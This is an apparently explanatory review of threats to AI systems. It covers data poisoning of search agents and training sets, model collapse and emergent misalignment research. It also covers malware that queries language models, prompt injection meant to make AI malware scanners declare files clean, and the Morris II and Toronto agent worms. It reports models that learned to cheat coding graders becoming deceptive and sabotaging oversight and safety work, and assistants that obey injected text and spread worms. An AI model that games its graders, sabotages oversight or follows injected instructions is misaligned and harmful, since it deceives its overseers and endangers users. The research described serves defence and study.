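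All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a newer model might accept less false text. The researchers also assumed that moderators would leave the false text up and that search engines would index it. They couldn't test commercial agents without posting false text on real sites, so they instead counted the agents' citations to publicly editable sites. These made up 12% of citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and three of 748 in OpenAI's Deep Research. The count excludes pages that an agent read without citing, but OpenAI's agent was probably much less exposed.

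Companies have an obvious motive to feed false text to AI systems. 404 Media reported that the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about self-experimentation, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy, saying that companies selling these treatments had been secretly spamming the community to influence chatbots. Zhang and colleagues then tested the agent on 460 questions about supplements, most about substances that US regulators have not approved. With one altered page per question, the agent recommended a nonexistent compound in 46 of 460 reports (10%).

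The defences they tried were not very satisfactory. A filter for unnatural text would have kept the poison and removed real users' posts, because the promotional sentences were more fluent than ordinary Reddit comments. Comparing the finished reports with clean ones didn't help either, since a poisoned report differed by only a sentence or so. Blocking all publicly editable sites did stop the attack. The researchers object that this lowers the quality of the reports, but their own quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale. They consider that score too crude to reflect the loss of first-hand experience. They may be right, but blocking these sites still looks worthwhile for medical questions.

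### The Pravda network

A much larger campaign promotes Russian state propaganda. In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a coordinated group of more than 190 websites, now usually called the Pravda network. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded in February 2025 that the network's main purpose was probably to influence AI systems rather than human readers. Meduza (2025) reports that this tactic is now called "LLM grooming".

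The following month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. NewsGuard tested the chatbots on 15 false narratives from the network and found that they repeated the narratives in 33% of answers (Shumlianskyi, 2025, *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*).

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute both NewsGuard's figure and the explanation for it. They object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions, used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counted answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation. In their own audit in April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 questions, four times from each of two countries, and got 416 answers. Only 21 of these (5%) supported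 a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) referred to a Pravda site, and four of those used it to support the false claim.

The researchers argue that the chatbots referred to the Pravda network because of data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. Ten of the 13 questions were narrow. Five of these came from NewsGuard, and the other five closely followed details that appeared only in Pravda stories. All 34 references to the network appeared in answers to these ten questions. The three questions about well-known claims, which reputable outlets had widely debunked, produced none.

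The 5% figure is less reliable than 416 answers would suggest, because three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same result each time the researchers repeated a question. The audit therefore provides little more information than 52 answers would (13 questions to four chatbots). It also tested only English. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers, but almost all the references to Pravda sites came from Copilot. Gemini's errors may therefore have come from other websites, from its training data, or from going along with the question.

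Data voids and deliberate manipulation can also occur together. Someone who wants to influence chatbots would do best to publish on subjects that nobody else covers, as the Pravda network did with its stories about biological laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people may create data voids on purpose. Their audit is good evidence that an ordinary user asking about a well-covered subject will rarely see the network's claims, but weaker evidence that the campaign has no effect on questions that no other source covers.

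Neither audit shows that the network has corrupted a trained model. A chatbot that links to a Pravda article found it through a search, and NewsGuard itself, as Meduza quotes it, wrote of the network infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data". Asking the same questions with web search switched off would help to distinguish the effects of corrupted training data from those of search results.

At least one developer, the Latvian language technology company Tilde, has tried to keep such text out of its training data. It removed sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from the data for its TildeOpen model, and also filtered its Russian-language data by topic. Its researchers know of no earlier language model whose developer filtered state propaganda in this way. Removing sites works only for addresses the developer already knows, and it wouldn't stop a chatbot built on the model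 from retrieving a Pravda page later.

### Expired domains and well-timed edits

The Pravda network tries to get its text into training data by publishing a large amount of it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and colleagues showed that outsiders who knew how a dataset was put together could do this with far less material.

One attack works on image datasets that contain only captions and web addresses. Each developer downloads the images from the original sites, so anyone who registers an expired domain name can put a different picture at the old address. Developers who use the dataset after that receive the attacker's picture instead of the one the dataset's makers checked.

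Carlini and colleagues calculated that buying $60 worth of expired domains would have given them control of 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images. Earlier experiments had planted backdoors in models trained on such data by corrupting a similar share of it. The researchers examined ten datasets and found all of them vulnerable to the attack.

The second attack uses Wikipedia, which many developers include in their training data as a downloadable snapshot. The program that made the snapshots copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach a particular article and insert false text just beforehand. Volunteers usually remove vandalism fairly quickly, but the snapshot would still contain the false text if they reverted the edit after the program had copied the article. The researchers did not try this on the live site.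 They estimated from records of past snapshots and reverted edits that an attacker could get changes into about 6.5% of articles.

Some dataset makers have since adopted the main remedy for the first attack. DataComp, a large image collection from 2023, lists a cryptographic hash for every picture, and img2dataset, a popular download tool, can check such hashes and reject any file that has changed. The check also rejects pictures that have changed harmlessly, for example because a site recompressed them, so developers who use it lose some good data. It cannot detect a picture that was already poisoned when the maker computed the hash. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommended copying articles in a random order or giving volunteers time to correct recent edits before a snapshot becomes final. Developers can get similar protection by checking the revision history and leaving out text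 that volunteers soon removed.

Developers of language models mostly use archives such as Common Crawl, which store the text of each page as the crawler found it. Buying a domain afterwards doesn't alter the stored copy, but it can affect the next crawl, and the new owner inherits any links and reputation the old site had.

### Poisoning as protest

Some people feed bad data to AI systems to discourage copying, rather than to sell something or spread propaganda. Many artists and site owners object that AI companies copy their work without permission or payment. Site owners can publish a file to ask crawlers to stay away, but a crawler's operator can ignore the request, so some owners have looked for ways to penalize copying.

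Nightshade, a free program from the University of Chicago, lets artists alter their own pictures to corrupt image models that train on them. For example, it can slightly change the pixels in a picture of a dog so that a person still sees a dog but a model's internal description resembles that of a cat. The caption still mentions a dog, so a model that trains on enough of these pictures begins to draw cats when users ask for dogs. A small number can be enough because even a huge dataset contains few pictures of most subjects. In the Chicago researchers' tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures corrupted a prompt in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. The damage also spread to related words. Unlike a backdoor, it affects anyone who uses an ordinary word in a prompt.

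The researchers say they want to make unlicensed pictures expensive enough to use that companies will prefer to pay for licences, not to destroy image models. It is uncertain how long this can work. In 2025 another research team presented LightShed, a program that recognised Nightshade's alterations with 99.98% accuracy and could remove much of their effect. A company that cleans its data this way still has to pay for the cleaning, so the artists may get part of what they wanted.

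Site owners can set up decoy pages for crawlers. Nepenthes, a program from 2025, generates endless pages that link to one another and can fill them with meaningless text. A crawler that follows the links wastes time and may collect that text. The internet company Cloudflare offers a milder version called AI Labyrinth, which leads suspected crawlers into AI-generated pages that human visitors don't normally see. Cloudflare says it uses factual material to avoid spreading misinformation, so the decoys are meant to waste a crawler's resources, not to corrupt a model. They could still add to the AI-generated text in training data, which can degrade later models even without an attacker.

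TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage" from such protests. People who ask a chatbot about their health or an election did not scrape anyone's website, and they may not know that a protest has affected the answer. This objection is strongest against open campaigns such as r/poisonai, whose posts reach every search engine and anyone who finds them. Artists who alter only their own pictures mainly harm the companies that took them, though users of the resulting model also get worse images. Decoys shown only to crawlers that ignored a request to stay away are even easier to defend.

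Reddit has left r/poisonai alone. A spokesperson told AdNews that the community "is clearly satire" and that its posts would not generally count as misleading under the site's rules. That is reasonable for posts read on Reddit, where the community's name and dozens of equally ridiculous claims are visible. An AI summary omits that context and presents a post's claim in the same neutral style as a correct answer.

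## Bad data without an attacker

Training data can also harm a model when no attacker planted it. In one group of experiments, models trained on text that earlier models had written, and over several generations they lost whatever was rare in the original data. In another, a model trained on flawed examples of a single task began to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

### Models trained on earlier models' output

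As people publish more AI-written text, crawlers collect it and later models train on it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested what happens when this goes on for several generations. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, had it write another, and continued this way for nine generations.

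Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the first model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text from 115 to 34. The later models were trained on generated text instead, and their perplexity was 20 to 28 points worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled but recognisable sentences about churches, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

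Shumailov and colleagues call this model collapse. In its early stage, a model loses the improbable facts and phrasings in the tails of the original distribution. In the late stage, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less. When every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance declined only slightly. However, that run made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the original articles.

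The researchers generated text with beam search, which probably made the decline faster because it looks for highly probable continuations and so drops rare phrasings even if the model has learned them. The models also repeated themselves a great deal, but repetition alone does not explain the collapse, because penalising it roughly doubled the perplexity.

### The simplest case

The same loss occurs with a normal distribution, where it is easy to calculate. Given $n$ samples from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, maximum likelihood fits a new one by choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. These are the samples' average and their average squared distance from it. Samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the fitted variance tends to be too small, averaging $(1-1/n)\sigma^2$.

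Now draw $n$ new samples from the fitted distribution, discard the old ones and fit again. Every round shrinks the expected variance by the same factor, so after $k$ rounds it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2]=\sigma^2\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^k$$

Averaged over many repetitions with 100 samples, 99% of the variance remains after one round, about 37% after 100 rounds, and less than 1% after 500. With 10,000 samples, 99% still remains after 100 rounds. The typical run keeps less than the average, because a few runs in which the variance happened to grow pull the average up. With 100 samples, the median run keeps only about 13% of the variance after 100 rounds.

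The usual correction for the bias is to divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$. The expected variance then stays constant, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance in any one run still goes to zero with probability one. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one, and long products of such factors tend to shrink. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance.

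In text, rare words disappear first. Suppose a model only learns how often each word occurs. If a word is expected once on average in the next sample, the chance that it is missing is about $e^{-1}$, or 37%, and no later model can bring it back. For a word expected ten times, the chance is about 0.005%. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that the number of rounds it takes to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original data. For a normal distribution, the number of rounds before the spread disappears grows roughly in proportion to the sample size $n$. Total collapse would therefore be very slow with developers' huge datasets, although some of the rarest material could disappear in the first round.

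### Replacing data or adding to it

All these calculations assume that each generation throws away the previous data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with keeping it. The researchers trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written these stories, so even the "real" data was synthetic. The models' error on the original stories rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones.

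The larger size of the accumulated dataset does not fully explain the benefit, because models trained on an equally large dataset of purely generated stories still got worse, but more slowly. Accumulation was less effective for a model that generates pictures of faces. Its error kept rising, though much more slowly than with replacement, and details such as glasses disappeared.

Linear regression shows why keeping the data helps. In this simple model, the program fits a linear relationship to a batch of examples, uses the fit to label a new batch with some random noise, and fits again. Let $E_1$ be the expected error after the first round. From the formulas in *Context Collapse* (2026), the error after $k$ rounds is

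$$E_k=k\,E_1\ \text{ with replacement},\qquad E_k\le E_1\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{k^2}\right)\ \text{ with accumulation}$$

If each batch replaces the last, the error after 100 rounds is 100 times the first round's, but if the batches accumulate, it stays below 1.65 times the first round's however many rounds follow. The tenth batch, for example, makes up only a tenth of the accumulated data, so its noise moves the fit about a tenth as far as the first batch's did and adds about a hundredth as much squared error.

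Accumulation also keeps a fitted normal distribution from collapsing. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, proved that if the original $n$ real samples stay in the dataset, the expected variance never falls below $1-2/n$ of its true value, or 98% for 100 samples, however much generated data is added. If every new batch also contains a fixed share of real data, however small, the fit eventually converges on the true distribution, even though the real samples aren't labeled as real. The estimate of the mean improves at the best possible rate when less than half of each batch is generated, and increasingly slowly as the generated share rises above half.

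Some researchers are much more pessimistic. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery is then nearly impossible. *Context Collapse* describes theoretical work in which 0.1% synthetic data was enough to stop a model from improving as its dataset grew.

Part of this disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, while another said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. Generated data can make a model worse than the same amount of human data would have, without the damage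 growing with each generation.

### Which condition real training resembles

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that accumulating data is much closer to what developers do. Existing web text remains available after a model is trained, and leading developers already hold large collections of human text. Their datasets have also been growing. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, its second on 2 trillion and its third on 15 trillion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes keeping real human data in the training set as the standard precaution.

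Turgeman and Tirer observe that models have continued to improve dramatically even though developers still use uncurated web data. This is good evidence against the most extreme predictions, in which later models become useless. It is weaker evidence that generated text does no harm, because better training methods and more computing power could hide a moderate loss in performance.

Real training doesn't match the accumulation experiments exactly, either. Developers select part of the available text instead of using all of it, and the human share of that text is falling. In experiments that trained models on a sample of the accumulated data, the error seemed to level off, but Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no proof that it must. Their argument also depends on how developers collect data, and they did not measure how much of that data AI had written.

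They still expect models to lose some rare material, though they can't say how much or how quickly. Average error can hide such losses. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses school mathematics problems to compare Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning on accumulated synthetic data. The model got better at skills it was already good at and worse at some it was weak at. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that speakers of languages with little written text have the most to lose, since generated text can easily outnumber the real text in their language and collecting more is expensive.

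### Insecure code and malicious answers

Flawed data can also change how a model behaves on subjects unrelated to the data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw the answer did not mention. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

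*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two control datasets on which researchers also fine-tuned models. One contained secure code, and the other contained insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Neither produced the effect, so neither training on code nor the flaws alone caused it. The effect seems to have depended on the assistant giving flawed code to someone who had not asked for it.

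*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, found that the effect isn't specific to code. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Only the incorrect answers made the model misaligned, and they did so in every field. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, for instance, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit cash. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones.

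### Why the behaviour spreads

The leading explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad answers makes a malicious character more prominent because imitating it lowers the error on the training examples, and the model then shows the character's other habits too. Wang and colleagues looked for this character with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into components, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. One component was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned models, which is much better evidence than a correlation.

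Later studies mostly support this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes finding a similar component before training any misaligned model, so it is unlikely to be just a by-product of the bad training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, made open-weight models misaligned in up to 62% of answers by strengthening single components. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated those components and found recurring stories about villains and domination, presumably written with no intent to corrupt a language model.

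This leaves open why a model doesn't just learn to write insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) showed that a model can learn the narrow behaviour alone if training also penalises it for drifting from the original model's predictions. Without this penalty, the model learns the general behaviour because it fits the training data better and is less sensitive to small changes in the model.

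*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a different explanation, that narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's safety training. This may contribute, but Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, although it had little safety training to lose.

### How it could happen by accident

The researchers in these experiments produced the bad answers deliberately and used them in large proportions. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in a dataset of 6,000, mild misalignment appeared once 75% of the code was insecure, or once 25% of the health advice was wrong. A developer is unlikely to collect code that bad by accident, but collecting health advice that is 25% wrong is more plausible, for example by scraping answers from a poorly moderated forum. Fine-tuning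 on ordinary human-written data produced at most mild misalignment, in models that had also become slightly incoherent.

Reinforcement learning is a more plausible route. A program that grades a model's work may contain mistakes, and the model can earn high scores by exploiting them. Wang and colleagues trained models that cheated on real coding problems in this way. The models passed the main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans described a similar experiment at Anthropic, in which a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks then worked on a real codebase for safety research and tried to sabotage the work.

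A developer can pass on misalignment even through data with no visible mistakes. Anthropic reports that subliminal learning, which Clarke and colleagues used to plant a backdoor with lists of numbers, can transmit misalignment as well as harmless preferences. This happens only when the model that writes the data and the model trained on it have the same base model. They often do when a developer uses one version of a model to write training data for the next, so an unnoticed fault in the first version could reach the second.

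### Remedies

Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse, at least by the standard tests. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Training on good examples from another field was better at hiding the general misalignment than at removing the original tendency to write insecure code.

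A developer can also monitor the component associated with malicious characters during training. In the mixed datasets, its activity rose when only 5% of the answers were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Such a rise could serve as an early warning, though Wang and colleagues already knew which behaviour they were looking for.

*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026) reports that inoculation prompting and mixing in good data also suppress the effect on standard tests. Inoculation prompting uses training instructions that openly ask for the bad behaviour, as in Clarke and colleagues' cheating experiment, and works much as the educational requests did in the original control. However, standard tests may miss the remaining effect because they leave out the instruction.

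### Accident and attack

Accidental damage can look just like damage from an attack. If a model starts recommending insecure code, nobody can tell from its answers whether the developer collected careless examples or somebody planted them. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could cause emergent misalignment through a company's fine-tuning service, using wrong answers that look harmless. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

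The difference matters most when a developer chooses a defence. Accidental faults that are common enough to cause emergent misalignment are fairly easy to find. If a quarter of the answers in a dataset are wrong, a random sample of 20 will include at least one wrong answer 99.7% of the time, although the reviewer still has to recognise it. An attacker who needs only 250 poisoned documents can hide them among 200 million clean ones. A reviewer would then have to read about 2.4 million documents for a 95% chance of finding one.

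An attacker also adapts. Suppose a filter catches 90% of wrong answers. If the wrong answers are accidental, the filter cuts their share of the dataset from 25% to about 3%, and it should work about as well on the next batch from the same source. An attacker who can test examples on the filter will discard the ones it catches and submit more like the ones it misses. The 90% figure is then a poor guide to how much poison gets through, and the developer has to keep testing the filter against people who are trying to beat it.

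## Malware that uses a language model while it runs

Since 2025, attackers have been building malware that sends requests to a language model during an attack and runs the output. The author of ordinary malware decides in advance which files it will copy and which commands it will run, and antivirus programs can recognise it by signatures, sequences of code that recur in every copy. Some ordinary malware also receives instructions from a command-and-control server, a computer that the attacker operates, but the attacker still has to supply those instructions. When malware uses a language model, the harmful code may not exist until the malware is already on the victim's computer, and it can differ from one infection to the next.

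This differs from having a chatbot help write malware beforehand, which produces an ordinary program with fixed instructions.

### Four programs that call a model

Much of the public evidence comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) covers PROMPTSTEAL, PROMPTFLUX and PromptLock, and the 2026 tracker adds HONESTCUE.

| Program | Model | What it requested | Status |
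|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL (LameHug) | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Commands to collect system details and documents | Used against Ukraine |
| PROMPTFLUX | Google's Gemini | New versions of its own code | Experimental |
| HONESTCUE | Google's Gemini | Code to download and run more malware | Probably experimental |
| PromptLock | OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b | Scripts to search, copy and encrypt files | Research prototype |

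APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used the PROMPTSTEAL malware against Ukraine in 2025. Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported it that July under the name LameHug. The program is disguised as an image generator. While the user types descriptions of pictures, it sends fixed prompts to the Qwen language model, which returns Windows commands. The program runs these commands without checking them and sends the results to the attackers' server. PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen query a language model in a live operation.

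The model contributed fairly little to this attack. The attackers had already decided what to steal, and a competent programmer could have written the same commands in advance. Using the model kept those commands out of the file, which makes the file harder for a scanner to recognise, but a wrong answer from the model could make the theft fail.

PROMPTFLUX, which Google found in June 2025, uses a language model to disguise itself. It requests code that antivirus software will not recognise, and one variant requests a rewrite of its whole code every hour. Each rewrite has to keep the access key and the instructions for the next one, so a single mistake could stop the process. If 95% of rewrites worked and the program didn't test them before replacing itself, its chance of surviving a day of 24 rewrites would be $0.95^{24}$, or about 29%.

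PROMPTFLUX also tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders. But its developer had switched off a self-updating function in some samples and limited the number of requests to Gemini, which suggests that the program was still in testing. Google's analysts saw no sign that it could break into a victim's computer or network.

HONESTCUE, malware from September 2025, prompts Gemini to write a short program that downloads a file and runs it. It then compiles the program in memory, so this stage leaves no file on the disk for antivirus software to scan. Ordinary installers also download and run files, so a model that sees only the request has no good reason to refuse it. One account had submitted the samples, with small changes from one to the next, to VirusTotal, a public malware scanning service. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that a single person or small group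 was probably still testing the idea.

PromptLock is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to unlock them. While it runs, it uses a language model to write scripts that work on both Windows and Linux. The security company ESET announced it in August 2025 as the first ransomware powered by AI. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their prototype, which they had uploaded to VirusTotal during testing. PromptLock shows that such ransomware can be built, but it isn't evidence that criminals have used it.

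QUIETVAULT, a fifth program on Google's 2025 list, steals developers' access tokens, then uses AI command-line tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for other secrets. It therefore doesn't need its own access to a model. Attackers have used it in real operations. Miasma, a conventional worm, also targets AI coding tools.

In February 2026, Google's analysts still judged that none of these techniques had fundamentally changed the threat. Attackers have continued to develop them since. In October, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, reported that it had seen a new command-and-control framework with built-in AI, called NIK C2, in the wild.

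### Text written to mislead AI scanners

FRUITSHELL is a reverse shell, a program that makes an infected computer connect to the attacker's server and run the commands it receives. It doesn't need a model for this, but it is on Google's list because it contains text meant to stop AI security systems from detecting or analysing it. This text is a prompt injection aimed at the language models that security companies now use to read suspicious files.

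Google reports that attackers have used FRUITSHELL, which is publicly available, but does not say whether its text has ever fooled a scanner. The best-known public test of a similar trick came in June 2025, when the security company Check Point examined a malware sample that contained instructions for an AI analyst to declare the file clean. Two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, did not follow the instructions. The test covered only one piece of text and two models, so it is weak evidence of how a better-written injection would do against a weaker scanner.

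Attackers evidently think the method is worth trying. *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Talos traced one such text to an instructor who teaches people to simulate attacks. The text appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in the wild.

Analysts can guard against these texts by not letting a language model decide alone whether a file is malicious. Conventional scanners don't follow English instructions, and neither do sandboxes, which are isolated computers that run a suspicious file and record what it does. If the file connects to an unknown server, the sandbox records the connection even if text in the file says it is harmless. A language model can still summarise the findings, with the file's text marked as evidence to examine.

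The text can also reveal the malware, since a legitimate program has little reason to contain instructions for an AI scanner. Talos looks for such text with CAIRN, a free tool it released in September 2026. CAIRN also looks for built-in requests to models, the internet addresses of model providers, and code that coordinates the answers. It uses information that other systems have already extracted from files, so analysts don't have to download or run the malware. The lowest of its three grades means only that a file contains strings related to AI, as many harmless programs do. The second requires a combination of traces suggesting that the malware uses the AI, and the third covers confirmed malware families.

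Programs like PROMPTFLUX can rewrite most of their code but still need some way to reach the model, and CAIRN exploits this need.

### The provider can cut off access

Malware that calls an outside model also depends on the model's provider, which has good reason to stop it. Each request passes through the provider's servers with a key that identifies an account. The provider can read the request, close the account, and look for other accounts that behave similarly. If every copy of the malware contains the same key, revoking that key stops them all from getting answers. Google disabled the accounts and other assets it linked to PROMPTFLUX, and used what it learned to make Gemini better at refusing such requests.

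Attackers can make this activity harder for the model provider to detect. APT28 probably used stolen keys for PROMPTSTEAL, so its requests would have appeared to come from legitimate customers. Other attackers have run whole agents on stolen models. Requests that look harmless, such as HONESTCUE's, also make detection harder because the provider may see nothing suspicious until somebody analyses the malware.

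Malware that uses an open-weight model may still depend on a server that can be blocked. PROMPTSTEAL's Qwen model is open-weight, but the malware reached it through Hugging Face's service, which could block the requests. PromptLock used Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware. PromptLock's model takes up more than ten gigabytes, so an attacker would have to either put it on a suitable computer belonging to the victim or run it on a separate server. Defenders can block that server like any other command-and-control server.

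CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that Talos described in September 2026, is designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It sends the same question to four models, and each votes for the next step from a fixed list: steal data, inject code, or make the malware survive a restart. The malware follows the option with the most votes and breaks ties by favouring DeepSeek, then Qwen, Mistral and Gemini. Because the models come from four providers, it can keep running if it loses one of the services, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026).

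Talos considers it the first publicly documented Windows malware to leave such tactical decisions to commercial models, without further commands from a person. The decisions are simple, and an ordinary program could choose among three options by a fixed rule. It is more useful to the attacker that the malware doesn't need a dedicated server to send it orders, so defenders have no such server to find and block. A company whose staff use these AI services may be reluctant to block the services' addresses. But the four AI providers the malware uses can all see its requests, and any of them could alert the others.

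Criminals would presumably prefer their own capable model, but they have had trouble building one. The underground service Xanthorox advertised a private, custom-built AI for writing malware. Google's analysts found that it ran on several commercial and other third-party AI products, including Gemini, and Google shut down the accounts they identified.

### Morris II and worms made of text

A worm can also spread through other people's AI systems without carrying its own model. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated this in 2024 with Morris II, a laboratory worm named after the Morris worm of 1988, one of the first internet worms. It spread between AI email assistants through text alone, much like the malicious email that Vassilev and colleagues describe.

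The attacker sends an email containing a prompt injection that tells the assistant to repeat the injection in its output and to do something harmful, such as include private information. The assistant stores the email with the user's other messages. When it later retrieves that email to help write a reply to somebody else, it may follow the injection and include it in the reply. The recipient's assistant then stores the reply, and the process can repeat. IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* describes another version, in which the researchers hid the injection in an image and got the assistant to forward it.

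Whether such a worm keeps growing depends on how many new assistants each infected one recruits. Suppose an assistant sends the text to $k$ people, a share $a$ of them use a vulnerable assistant, and a share $s$ of those assistants follow the instructions. On average, each infected assistant then recruits

$$R=k\,a\,s$$

others. With 50 recipients, 10% of them using a vulnerable assistant, and 30% of those assistants obeying, $R$ is 1.5 and the worm grows. If a safety update cuts obedience to 15%, $R$ falls to 0.75 and the worm dies out, even though some assistants still obey. These numbers are only illustrative, but they explain why a provider doesn't have to block every injection to stop a worm of this kind.

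Assistants have become more dangerous carriers since 2024, because many can now run commands and edit files as well as write email. In 2026, Nassi and two other researchers described a wider class of attacks, which they call promptware, in which prompt injections carry out the successive stages of a malware attack. The larger change is that freely available models have become good enough at hacking to direct a worm themselves. Unlike Morris II, a worm that carries its own model can attack ordinary computers whose owners have never used AI.

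### The Toronto worm

In June 2026, a team led from the University of Toronto reported building such a worm and testing it on an isolated network (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). The worm used an unaltered open-weight model from 2025, which the team has not named. The model fits on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory, the kind data centres use to run language models.

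WannaCry, the worm that infected more than 300,000 computers in 2017, relied on one flaw in Windows. The Toronto worm instead looks for a suitable way into each machine. It scans the network, picks a target and examines the services running there for a likely weakness. Once it can run commands on the target, it tries to gain administrator rights, then installs and starts a copy of itself. If the machine has a suitable GPU, the worm can install the model there too. Copies of the worm on weaker machines, such as printers and cameras, send their requests to the model running elsewhere.

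Models of this size easily fail to keep track of long tasks, so the researchers divided the work among separate model calls. For example, one call proposes a plan and another checks it against earlier failures. The surrounding program also keeps notes, supplies relevant technical information, and makes the worm abandon an approach after repeated failures. Prewritten tools handle much of the copying. Without them, the model kept making syntax errors when it tried to install the worm's software. The worm's success therefore depended heavily on the researchers' engineering, and a criminal who downloaded the same model would still have to build something similar.

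The test network had 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows computers and simulated devices such as a printer and a camera. The researchers gave every machine at least one known type of weakness, such as outdated software, a default password or a faulty web form. They released the worm from one extra machine, let it run for seven days without human help, and repeated this 15 times.

| Stage | Success rate | Average number of machines per run |
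|---|---|---|
| Identify a planted weakness | 82% of attempts | 31.3 |
| Gain administrator rights | 44% of attempts | 23.1 |
| Start a new copy | 88% of machines taken over | 20.4 |

The worm's copies made further copies, for an average of 5.1 generations, and it reached a seventh generation in two runs. The paper gives the share of the network it exploited as 73.8%, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. The higher figure appears to be the share it exploited of the 31.3 machines on which it had identified the weakness.

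In 66% of failed attempts to take over a machine, the model chose a suitable attack but wrote faulty code or used a tool incorrectly. In another 25%, it knew the type of weakness but could not locate it exactly. The worm did best at gaining higher privileges on machines it could already access and at attacking network services. It did worse on websites and Windows. Better models should make fewer of these errors, because the errors are largely ordinary programming mistakes.

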